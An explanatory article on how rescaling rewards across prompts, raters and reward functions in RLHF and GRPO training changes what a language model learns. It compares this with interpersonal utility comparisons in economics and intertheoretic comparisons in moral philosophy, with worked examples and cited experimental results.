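# Normalizing rewards across prompts and raters, and what it shares with comparing utilities between people and moral theories

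## What is reward normalization, and why is it like comparing people or moral theories?

Reward normalization shifts and rescales the numerical scores used to train a language model so that scores from different sources, or for different inputs, have the same average and spread. Training adds these scores together, so choosing how to rescale them also means choosing how much each source or input counts relative to the others. Economists have faced this choice since at least the 1930s when comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Moral philosophers face it when they ask how someone unsure which moral theory is true should act.

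### One pass through the training loop

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A *prompt* is the input a model responds to, and a *response* is the text it produces. The *policy* is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. *Raters* are people who score or compare responses. Most often, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

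Developers fit a *reward model* to many such choices. This is usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced so that, given a prompt and a response, it outputs a single score meant to predict what raters would prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so the zero point of a reward is arbitrary even before reinforcement learning begins.

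Now take one prompt, say a request to explain why the sky is blue. The policy writes four responses and the reward model scores them 2, 4, 4 and 6. The average is 4. A response's *advantage* is how much better it scored than some baseline. With the average as baseline, the advantages are −2, 0, 0 and 2. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the update that follows in a form common to the whole family of algorithms:

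change in parameters ∝ advantage × ∇ log π(response | prompt)

The second factor is the direction to move the model's parameters to make the response more likely. The update moves them in that direction if the advantage is positive and the opposite way if it is negative. Here the policy becomes more likely to write the response that scored 6 and less likely to write the one that scored 2, while the two middling responses have no effect. Many versions also penalize the policy for drifting far from its starting model. The loop repeats over thousands of batches of prompts.

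The size of the advantage matters as well as its sign. Each update averages over a batch of prompts. Other things equal, an advantage of 20 on one prompt has ten times as much weight in that average as an advantage of 2 on another.

### The formula, and three places to apply it

The commonest normalization is standardization:

z = (r − m) / s

Here r is a raw score, m is the mean of a set of scores, and s is the set's standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. For 2, 4, 4 and 6, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the standardized scores are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Raw scores of 20, 40, 40 and 60 from a reward model would give the same standardized scores, as would 102, 104, 104 and 106.

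Developers also have to choose which scores go into m and s, and they do this in at least three ways. One is to standardize per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question (64 in the original experiments). It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage.

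Another method is to standardize each rater's scores using that rater's own mean and standard deviation, so that generous and harsh raters' scores are centred on the same point. *QoNext* (2025), a study of how people experience the content and speed of chatbot answers, did this with 15,768 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

Developers can also standardize each reward function separately, since training often uses several at once. In one experiment in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), one function awarded 0 or 1 for correct formatting, and another graded the correctness of the model's calls to outside software from −3 to 3. Developers commonly add the raw rewards and standardize the sum. The correctness grade can then move the total six times as far as the format check can, only because it was given a wider range. GDPO instead standardizes each function's scores within the prompt's group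 and then adds them.

### Why one person's utility has no natural unit

In economics, utility represents a person's preferences as numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if someone's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Suppose Alice likes coffee better than tea and tea better than water, and is indifferent between tea for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water. If water is 0 and coffee is 1, tea has to be 0.7. If water is 50 and coffee is 150, tea has to be 120, and these numbers represent the same preferences as the first set.

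Multiplying the first set by 100 and adding 50 gives the second. Multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant is a *positive affine transformation*. Alice's choices among gambles determine the ratios between her utility gaps (the step from water to tea is seven tenths of the step from water to coffee), but they don't determine the zero or the unit of her utility scale.

Nothing else is left open, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) includes a proof of this for reward functions. A policy is a gamble over responses, so a reward function ranks policies by their expected reward. Suppose two reward functions rank all policies alike. Then the expected reward under one must be some increasing function f of the expected reward under the other. Now mix two policies, following one with probability λ and the other with probability 1 − λ. Both expected rewards mix in that same proportion,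 which gives

f(λs + (1 − λ)t) = λf(s) + (1 − λ)f(t)

for any two reward levels s and t. Only a straight line has that property, so f(t) = at + b with a greater than zero.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), ask whether the difference between coffee and tea for Alice could be twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob. The two utility functions alone give this claim no meaning, because doubling all of Alice's numbers leaves her preferences unchanged but doubles the ratio of her difference to Bob's. A claim that compares one person's utility difference with another's is an *interpersonal comparison*. People make such claims all the time, but the information behind them has to come from something other than each person's choices among gambles.

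Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, quote a 1957 remark by the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that two people seem to have no "outside thing" which both could measure to relate their units, and then describe what such a thing would look like. Suppose everyone's utility equals the amount they hold of some particular good plus a term that depends on everything else. One more unit of that good then adds exactly 1 to anyone's utility, so it can serve as a common unit. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that equal utilities in this unit reflect equal felt welfare. When several common units are possible, adding up people's utilities will generally rank social outcomes differently depending on the unit, and choosing among the units takes further economic or normative considerations.

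The same problem arises in training when rewards come from human raters. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) models each rater's score on a 0–100 scale as a slope times a shared reward, plus an offset and noise, because real raters differ in an affine way: some compress the scale, some stretch it and some start from a different baseline. A steep slope may mean that a rater cares a great deal about quality, or only that the rater likes the ends of the scale, and the scores are consistent with both explanations. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue that when raters really disagree, fitting a single reward model aggregates their preferences rather than estimating one hidden truth, and implicitly settles the trade-offs between people.

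### A sum whose winner depends on the units

Suppose Alice and Bob both score two responses, P and Q, to the same prompt, and the developer adds their scores.

| | Response P | Response Q |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 7 | 4 |
| Sum after multiplying Bob's scores by ten | 16 | 22 |

P wins on the original scores. If we multiply Bob's scores by ten, Q wins, even though Bob still prefers Q to P and would make the same choices among gambles. Adding a constant to Bob's scores would not change the winner, since both responses would gain the same amount.

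If each scorer has a weight w and the developer divides that scorer's numbers by d, w and d affect the winner only through their ratio, w/d. So dividing someone's scores by ten has the same effect as cutting their weight to a tenth.

Standardization removes the dependence on Bob's units. Alice's scores become 1 and −1 and Bob's become −1 and 1, no matter what either set was multiplied by beforehand. Both responses now sum to zero, so they tie. If two equally weighted scorers disagree about which of two responses is better, the responses will always tie under this rule, even if one preference is mild and the other strong. Using this formula therefore means assuming that Alice's gap equals Bob's, without measuring how they compare. That assumption may be reasonable, but it needs an argument.

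The standard argument for adding scores is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to language models. If each user's preferences and society's preferences all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, if society is indifferent between two options whenever every user is, and if society treats users symmetrically, then the social objective must be the sum of the users' utilities, up to a positive affine transformation. This is a strong reason to add utilities, but it does not provide a common scale for them, because treating users symmetrically already assumes one.

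### The same problem between moral theories

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true can treat the theories rather as a developer treats scorers. The *choice-worthiness* of an option is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given theory. Gaps in choice-worthiness make sense within a theory: most theories imply that the reasons against murder are much stronger than the reasons against lying. The most widely suggested rule for acting under such uncertainty is to maximize expected choice-worthiness. For each option, multiply the choice-worthiness it has on each theory by one's credence in that theory (the probability one gives to its being true), add up the products, and choose the option with the highest total:

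expected choice-worthiness of A = Σ credence in theory i × choice-worthiness of A on theory i

The rule needs *intertheoretic comparisons*, which are claims about how a difference in choice-worthiness on one theory compares with a difference on another. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord illustrate the difficulty with two versions of utilitarianism. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. An option that halves average wellbeing and quadruples the population is wrong on the average view but required on the total view.

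For example, a choice might be between one billion people with a wellbeing of 10 each and four billion people at 5. Choosing the larger population lowers the average by 5 and raises the total from 10 billion to 20 billion. Someone with equal credence in average and total utilitarianism who puts these figures into the formula will choose the larger population, and would do so even with 1% credence in the total view. If total wellbeing is instead counted in units of ten billion, the total rises only from 1 to 2, so the loss of 5 on the average view outweighs the gain and the same person chooses the smaller population. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes and gambles the same way in both units.

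Some philosophers conclude that the comparison cannot be made. John Broome has argued that each theory values a change in population in its own units, and that those units may be incomparable. Others who think intertheoretic comparisons are always or nearly always impossible have taken this as a strong reason to reject the rule of maximizing expected choice-worthiness. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord try to save the rule by rescaling each theory's scores so that some statistic, such as their range or variance, is the same for every theory. They call the interpersonal and intertheoretic problems "formally analogous", and the formulas do match, with credences in place of people's weights and choice-worthiness in place of utility. A developer's weighted sum of reward functions has the same form.

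### Comparing scorers and comparing contexts

Alice and Bob judged the same two responses. We can also compare one scorer's judgments across different *contexts*, which in training means different prompts. Suppose a reward model scores two answers about a drug dose −50 and 50, and two replies to a greeting 0 and 1. The raw gap is a hundred times as large for the dosage prompt as for the greeting. Per-prompt standardization turns both pairs into −1 and 1.

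Engineers often want this. *ThreadWeaver* (2025), a paper on parallel reasoning in language models, commends GRPO's standardization for making advantages "comparable across prompts". The experiments in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compare this standardization with two alternatives, dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch of prompts and subtracting the prompt's mean without dividing. Under either alternative, the dosage prompt keeps its hundredfold larger gap.

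A single formula can make scores comparable across both prompts and scorers. *DARC* (2026) is a method for choosing among candidate responses, each scored by several reward models. Because the models differ in scale and offset, it standardizes each model's scores within each prompt "to make aggregation meaningful". This puts the models on a common scale for each prompt separately. The rater-by-rater scores in *QoNext* put raters on a common scale, but not separately for each prompt.

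| Scheme | Scores that set the mean and standard deviation | Between scorers | Between contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* (GRPO) | One prompt's group of responses | Only one total reward to normalize | Same spread on every prompt where rewards differ |
| *QoNext* | One rater's ratings across questions | Same spread for every rater | A rater's own differences between questions survive |
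| *DARC* | One reward model's scores on one prompt | Same spread for every reward model | Same spread on every prompt |

Alice's and Bob's choices cannot show how her gap compares with his, because no single set of preferences covers them both. A single scorer, however, may well have preferences across prompts, such as accepting slightly duller greetings in exchange for safer dosage answers. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that two reward functions that rank all policies alike may differ by a separate additive constant on each prompt, but the multiplier must be the same on all of them. Subtracting each prompt's mean therefore preserves the scorer's ranking of policies, while dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation can change it. How much that matters depends on whether the scorer's preferences across prompts can be trusted. If the scorer is a reward model fitted to choices between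 two responses to the same prompt, its training data contain no examples of a rater giving up a better greeting for a safer dosage answer.

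## When does rescaling one prompt's rewards change what the model learns?

Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation can change how a reward function ranks policies without changing which policy is best. Suppose a model could choose its response to each prompt independently. Its average reward is then a sum of separate terms, one for each prompt, so the best policy gives every prompt its highest-scoring response. Multiplying the dosage prompt's rewards by 100 does not change which dosage answer scores highest. It can change the ranking of the other policies, but a model that can reach the best policy does not have to choose among them.

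*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a difference between two reward functions as harmless if it doesn't change the result one wants to compute from them. Under these ideal conditions, differences in the scale of each prompt's rewards are harmless for finding the optimal policy.

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards does not change how policies rank, so it is harmless in less ideal cases too. Subtracting the group's mean reward makes the estimated update less noisy without changing which policy is best.

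Real training, however, departs from the ideal in three ways, any one of which is enough to make the division change what the model learns. One set of parameters produces the responses to all prompts, developers often penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, and training stops before the optimum.

### Shared parameters

Suppose a model can pick up the habit of asking several follow-up questions before it answers. On questions about drug doses, which make up 40% of prompts, the habit raises the reward by 10. On questions about the tone of an email, the other 60%, it lowers the reward by 1. Suppose also that the model cannot have the habit on one kind of question only: it asks follow-up questions with the same probability q everywhere. The habit then changes the average reward by

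q × (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1) = 3.4q

and the best policy always asks (q = 1). Now rescale the rewards so that the gap between asking and not asking is 1 on every prompt. The change becomes

q × (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1) = −0.2q

and the best policy never asks.

| | Gain on dosage questions | Loss on tone questions | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 4 | 0.6 | Always ask |
| Normalized rewards | 0.4 | 0.6 | Never ask |

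Dividing by the standard deviation gives the same result. Two responses with probabilities q and 1 − q and a reward gap of d have a standard deviation of d√(q(1 − q)), so the division removes d and leaves equal gaps on both kinds of prompt. The habit then increases the average reward only if dosage questions make up more than half of the prompts, whereas with raw rewards they need to make up only more than one in eleven.

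If the model can learn separate probabilities for the two kinds of question, the disagreement disappears, because both sets of rewards then favour asking on every dosage question and never on a tone question.

Language models can of course tell a dosage question from a question about an email, so the practical issue is how much prompts still interfere. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, say that two prompts interfere negatively when a small update that raises the success rate on one tends to lower it on the other. They study training for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. For each prompt taken alone, the pass@k update is the ordinary update multiplied by a positive number, k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the current success rate. No single prompt's update changes direction, but the overall update can.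 Write w(x) for the multiplier on prompt x and a(x) for the inner product of that prompt's update with the overall one, which is negative when the two pull against each other. Then

inner product of the reweighted and original overall updates = average over prompts of w(x) × a(x)

If a(x) is never negative, no choice of positive weights can make the new update work against the old objective. If a(x) is negative for some prompts, as it is for the tone questions in the example above, putting enough weight on those prompts will make the update work against it.

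Barakat and colleagues also observed such a reversal in a real model. In five runs, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model for pass@8 and tested it on 500 held-out problems. After 500 steps, pass@8 had risen by 1.65 percentage points, while the ordinary success rate, pass@1, had fallen by 2.40. The cosine between the pass@8 and pass@1 update directions (1 if they coincide, −1 if they are opposite) had fallen from 0.03 to −0.25. But pass@8 weights problems far more unevenly than dividing by a standard deviation does. Its weight is about 3.8 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and less than a millionth for one it solves 90% of the time, whereas dividing by the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards would weight the two equally. The experiment therefore shows that reweighting problems can reverse an update, but not how often GRPO's milder reweighting does so.

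Other measurements suggest that the conflict is uneven. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that updates from chat and mathematics prompts conflict, and that how often and how strongly they do so varies between parts of the network. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), the updates for mathematics and question answering stayed nearly perpendicular over the model as a whole, even though mathematics performance later dropped. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* compares 4,950 pairs of school mathematics problems and finds that their updates are nearly perpendicular at first and become increasingly coupled during training. Early in training, such prompts therefore come fairly close to the ideal of independent choice.

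Reward models have shared parameters as well. Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward model could fit separate comparisons independently if it could set each response's score freely. When all scores depend on the same parameters, fitting some comparisons better can mean fitting others worse, and a linear reward model can even rank a response below one that every rater likes less.

### A penalty for leaving the reference model

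The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy π has moved from a fixed reference model π_ref, usually the model at the start of training. For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where the sums run over responses y. To find the best policy, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

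Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put this into the objective and the reference probabilities cancel:

objective = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π\*(y))

The first term does not depend on π. The last sum is the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so π\* is the optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) bases its training method on this known result.

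Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards has no effect, because the constant cancels between the numerator and Z, but a change of scale does not cancel. The reward enters only through r/β, and (r/σ)/β = r/(σβ), so dividing a prompt's rewards by σ is the same as multiplying β by σ for that prompt. This strengthens the penalty on prompts whose rewards are widely spread and weakens it on prompts whose rewards have a narrow spread.

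In one example, β is 2, and a dosage prompt and a tone prompt each have two responses to which the reference model assigns equal probability. The two responses' rewards differ by 10 on the dosage prompt and by 1 on the tone prompt. The standard deviations under the reference model are half those gaps, 5 and 0.5.

| | Dosage prompt | Tone prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 10 | 1 |
| Probability of the better response, raw rewards | 0.99 | 0.62 |
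| Effective β after dividing by σ | 10 | 1 |
| Probability of the better response, normalized rewards | 0.73 | 0.73 |

With raw rewards, the trained model almost always gives the better dosage answer, and its tone stays close to what it was before training. With normalized rewards, it gives the worse dosage answer more than a quarter of the time, which is a worse result if the gap of 10 reflects ten times the importance. The prompts share no parameters in this example, so the difference comes from the penalty alone.

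*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates the KL divergence between the optimum and the starting model when rewards are 0 or 1. With standardized rewards, the divergence is about 1/(2β²) for every prompt, as long as β is not small. With raw rewards, it is about p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the starting model's success rate on the prompt. The divergence is then about thirteen times as large for a problem the model solves half the time as for one it solves once in fifty attempts.

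Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that, under a KL penalty, the optimal policy for pass@k is also optimal for single-attempt reward if each prompt's rewards are multiplied by k(1 − p\*)^(k−1), where p\* is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. Dividing the prompt's β by the same number has the same effect. For k = 4, the multiplier is about 2.9 if p\* is 10% and 0.004 if it is 90%. Rescaling prompts this way with k = 4 changes the goal from succeeding on one attempt to succeeding at least once in four attempts.

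Multiplying every prompt's rewards by the same constant amounts to changing β for the whole run. So, as *The Sign Estimator* observes, knowing utility up to a single positive scale is enough to determine the family of policies that different values of β produce. Using different constants for different prompts generally produces policies outside that family.

The equivalence assumes that σ is fixed and that the penalty isn't divided by it. GRPO recomputes σ from the current policy's samples, so the effective β drifts during training. Rafailov and colleagues describe an older practice of subtracting the penalty from the reward before optimizing. Dividing that difference by a constant would scale the reward and penalty together and leave the prompt's optimum unchanged. But GRPO's divisor varies, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that including the penalty in the reward before normalizing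 gives a different objective from adding it afterwards. Some developers avoid the issue by omitting the penalty. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out of its base recipe, in line with other large training runs.

### Stopping before the optimum

Even without a penalty or shared parameters, the scale of a prompt's rewards determines how fast its responses improve, because each update is proportional to the advantage. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* therefore treats division by σ as a separate step size for each prompt. The same reasoning applies to reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that expected reward rises slowly if the reward model's scores vary little across the starting policy's responses, however accurate the reward model is.

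Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, isolated this effect in a simulation. They gave each of 6,000 prompts a separate parameter, so that training on one prompt couldn't affect another, and drew the starting success rates from a real collection of math problems. With or without division by σ, the objective is highest when the model solves every prompt. But after 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest averaged a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

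Results with actual language models are weaker. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did equally well with and without dividing by σ for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, the version with division led by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones, but the lead then narrowed. For a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the difference was within the variation between random seeds. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, found no significant difference between normalizing within prompts, normalizing within batches and not normalizing. Khatri and colleagues also found that these three options performed similarly, and concluded that such choices mostly affect how efficiently training uses computing power and have little effect on final performance. *When "A or B" Is Less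 Likely than A* (2026) replaced GRPO's divisor with one running average for all questions, so that questions far from their target would get larger updates, but the difference was again within seed variation.

These null results are weak evidence about rewards whose scale varies widely. If a checker scores 16 responses to a prompt as 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and the scores are not all the same, their standard deviation is between 0.24 and 0.5. Dividing by it can therefore change one prompt's weight relative to another's by a factor of about two at most. If a reward model instead scores dosage answers 100 points apart and greetings 1 point apart, dividing by the standard deviation can change their relative weight by a factor of a hundred.

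### Where prompts stop resembling persons

A model could answer both the dosage questions and the tone questions perfectly. They compete only because they share something limited, such as parameters or training steps, so a larger model or a longer run can reduce the conflict and sometimes remove it.

People can rank the same options differently, and so can moral theories. *The Sign Estimator* describes a population in which most people slightly prefer one of two alternatives and the rest strongly prefer the other. Suppose 70% prefer the first by 1 unit and 30% prefer the second by 3. Adding up the raw utilities favours the second alternative, 0.9 to 0.7. If each person's preference counts as 1 unit instead, the first wins by 0.7 to 0.3. The arithmetic is the same as for the follow-up questions, but extra capacity would not help here, because one group's gain is the other's loss. Average and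 total utilitarianism can likewise rank the same two populations in opposite orders, however capable the agent choosing between them.

A developer can justify normalizing rewards across prompts as a way to reach a good policy sooner, and can test this by experiment. Whether a prompt deserves influence in its own right is a separate question. When people disagree, however, the choice of scale still determines whose preferences the model follows, even if training goes as well as it can. But if the prompt reveals who is asking, the model can give Alice and Bob the responses they each prefer. Their disagreement then becomes a difference between contexts, as long as neither minds what the model tells the other.

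## Which prompts gain weight when rewards are divided by their own spread?

Dividing rewards by a group's standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the model's responses receive similar rewards. When a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, these are the prompts the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

### From a success rate to an arcsine

Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly, and let ∇p be the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises p fastest. In a large group of responses to the prompt, the rewards have a mean close to p and a standard deviation close to √(p(1 − p)).

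Without the division, a response's advantage is r − p, and the average update is

Σ π(y) (r(y) − p) ∇ log π(y) = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) − p Σ ∇π(y)

because π(y) ∇ log π(y) equals ∇π(y). The first sum on the right counts only correct responses, whose probabilities add up to p, so it equals ∇p. The second is zero, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1. The undivided update therefore raises p itself.

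GRPO's update is the same vector divided by the standard deviation:

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

To see what this update raises, we need a function of p whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The function 2 arcsin √p (arcsin is the inverse of the sine) has the slope

2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

so by the chain rule GRPO's update is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) establishes this for training in which the model learns only from its own latest samples. Over many prompts, GRPO with large groups raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, whereas the undivided update raises the average success rate.

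The slope measures how much a small improvement counts. It is 2 at p = 0.5, about 4.6 at 0.05 or 0.95, and about 10 at 0.01 or 0.99. So a gain of 0.1 percentage points on a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time makes up for a loss of about 0.5 points on one that it solves half the time. The division gives very easy prompts as much extra weight as very hard ones.

### Four treatments of the standard deviation

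Zichen Liu and colleagues called this reweighting a "question-level difficulty bias" in 2025 and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss treats responses of different lengths, so comparing it with GRPO does not always isolate the effect of dropping the division. DAPO, another 2025 variant, keeps the division but replaces groups in which every response earned the same reward with newly sampled ones. Global normalization divides by one standard deviation shared by all prompts in a batch.

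| Method | Treatment of the standard deviation | What the update raises, in large groups |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Divide by the group's own | 2 arcsin √p |
| Dr. GRPO | Do not divide | p |
| Global normalization | Divide by one value for the whole batch | p, with a common step size |
| DAPO | Divide by the group's own and replace groups where it is zero | 2 arcsin √p |

The unanimous groups that DAPO replaces contribute nothing under any of these methods, because all their advantages are zero. A group of G responses is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems that another model, Llama-3.1-8B, had attempted 64 times each.

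Replacing a unanimous group with a group from another prompt fills the batch with useful examples without changing the prompts' relative weights. If the trainer instead redraws the same prompt until its responses disagree, then with groups of eight, a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time gets about 18 times the weight of one that it solves half the time. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which redrew unanimous groups, DAPO raised the success rate on hard prompts fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

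### Do extreme or middling prompts dominate?

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, says the division gives more weight to groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A proof in *Harder Is Better* (2026) seems to contradict this. It shows that under GRPO, the absolute advantages of a group's G responses add up to 2G√(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of responses that are correct. This total is largest for prompts that the model solves half the time.

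Both are correct. Hou's statement is about the weight on each unit of improvement, while the proof is about the total size of the update, which also depends on how easily p changes. Suppose a single parameter controls p through a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The size of the update is then the curve's slope, p(1 − p), multiplied by the weight.

| Success rate | Weight without division | Weight with division | Update without division | Update with division |
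|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 1 | 4.6 | 0.048 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

A prompt with a 50% success rate gets the largest update with or without the division. But dividing by the spread raises the update for a prompt with a 99% success rate from 4% of the largest update to 20%.

Bay and Yearick used the Big-Math solve rates to estimate the effect of this division over a whole dataset. Without division, problems with solve rates below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total update size. With division and very large groups, they account for 24.7%. The share from problems with solve rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

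Groups in real training are small, which weakens the effect considerably. In their simulation with groups of eight, the share of the extreme problems was 14.3% without division and 17.0% with it. The reason is that a group of eight from a prompt at 0.99 is usually unanimous, and when it isn't, it typically contains one wrong answer, so the measured standard deviation is 0.33 and not the true 0.10. Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's update for a group with k right answers is exactly √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average directions ∇ log π for its right and its wrong responses. Averaging this over random groups gives the weight on a small improvement for any group size:

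| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 10 |

With groups of eight, then, extreme prompts get at most about 1.4 times the weight of middling ones.

### The case for dividing

The best argument for the division treats it as a way to choose step sizes. On a curved surface, a step that is too long can overshoot, and the safe length is inversely proportional to the curvature. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* proves that, for a simplified model with one correct answer per prompt, the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most a constant times p(1 − p). A bound proportional to √(p(1 − p)) also holds near the current parameters. Curvature is therefore low for prompts with p near 0 or 1, so training can safely take longer steps on them, and dividing by √(p(1 − p))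 lengthens those steps.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation improves the guarantee on how fast training converges by a factor of 2.5 times the average standard deviation, as long as that product is below 1. The proof assumes that updates for different prompts do not interfere. In the experiments, the factor ended at 0.28 on easier school maths problems and 0.45 on harder ones. A proxy for curvature also had a correlation of 0.41 with reward variance when both were measured at the same point in training.

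In the same experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy after 500 iterations, in per cent and averaged over three random seeds, was:

| | Easier school problems | Harder school problems | Competition problems, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide per prompt | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| Divide per batch | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| No division | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

The standard deviations across seeds were between 0.4 and 1.5 points. All three methods used the learning rate that worked best without division, so the choice of learning rate did not favor division. Dividing per batch beat no division by 1.0 to 1.6 points, even though it gives every prompt in a batch the same weight. Only the further 1.1 to 2.6 points gained by dividing per prompt can come from treating prompts differently.

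There is less evidence at 7 billion parameters. In a one-seed run on harder problems, per-prompt division finished about 6 points ahead of no division on a separate competition test. Where the model could already solve most of the problems, the three-seed averages were 85.9% with per-prompt division and 86.1% without.

Dividing rewards by their spread barely mattered when Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school maths for 80 steps, with eight answers per prompt. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% on two seeds, against 52.6% for one standard run. These gaps are about as large as the difference between seeds, and the Dr. GRPO runs also changed the length normalization.

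A developer can have the adaptive step size without the arcsine objective. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* introduces a variant that picks prompts with probability proportional to their standard deviation σ and then divides by σ as GRPO does. A prompt's expected contribution is proportional to

σ × (∇p / σ) = ∇p

so the variant raises the plain average success rate. Prompts near 0 or 1 get longer steps, but the trainer picks them less often. In the three-seed run at 7 billion parameters, this variant averaged 87.1%, about a point above the others. So even if the step-size argument is right, it does not show that an improvement at 99% deserves five times the weight of an improvement at 50%.

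### Noise on prompts where responses score alike

Reward models give graded scores that contain errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes a response's reward as its true quality plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on every prompt, while true quality has a standard deviation of 5 among answers to a dosage question and 0.2 among replies to a greeting. The observed rewards then have standard deviations of about 5.1 and 1.02.

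Without division, the greeting's advantages are a fifth as large as the dosage question's. Division makes them equally large, although noise accounts for 96% of the variance in the greeting's rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per prompt, division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with eight responses to each. The reward came from a Bradley–Terry model, which learns scores from people's choices between pairs of responses. Some runs rewarded quality alone, and others multiplied the quality score by a measure of how much a response differed from the others to the same prompt, either in word sequences or in meaning.

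| Reward | Division | General win rate (%) | Creative-writing win rate (%) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Yes | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality | No | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | Yes | 48.5 | 65.3 | 2.79 |
| Quality × different wording | No | 53.8 | 71.9 | 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | Yes | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Quality × different meaning | No | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

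Removing the division improved every figure except one creative-writing score, which fell by 0.9 points. On maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, it had little effect.

These results fit the noise explanation but don't establish it. Li and colleagues trained one model per setting and did not measure the noise in their reward model. Their objective also included a KL penalty, and dividing the reward changes the penalty's relative strength, as the previous section showed. The gains may partly come from that change.

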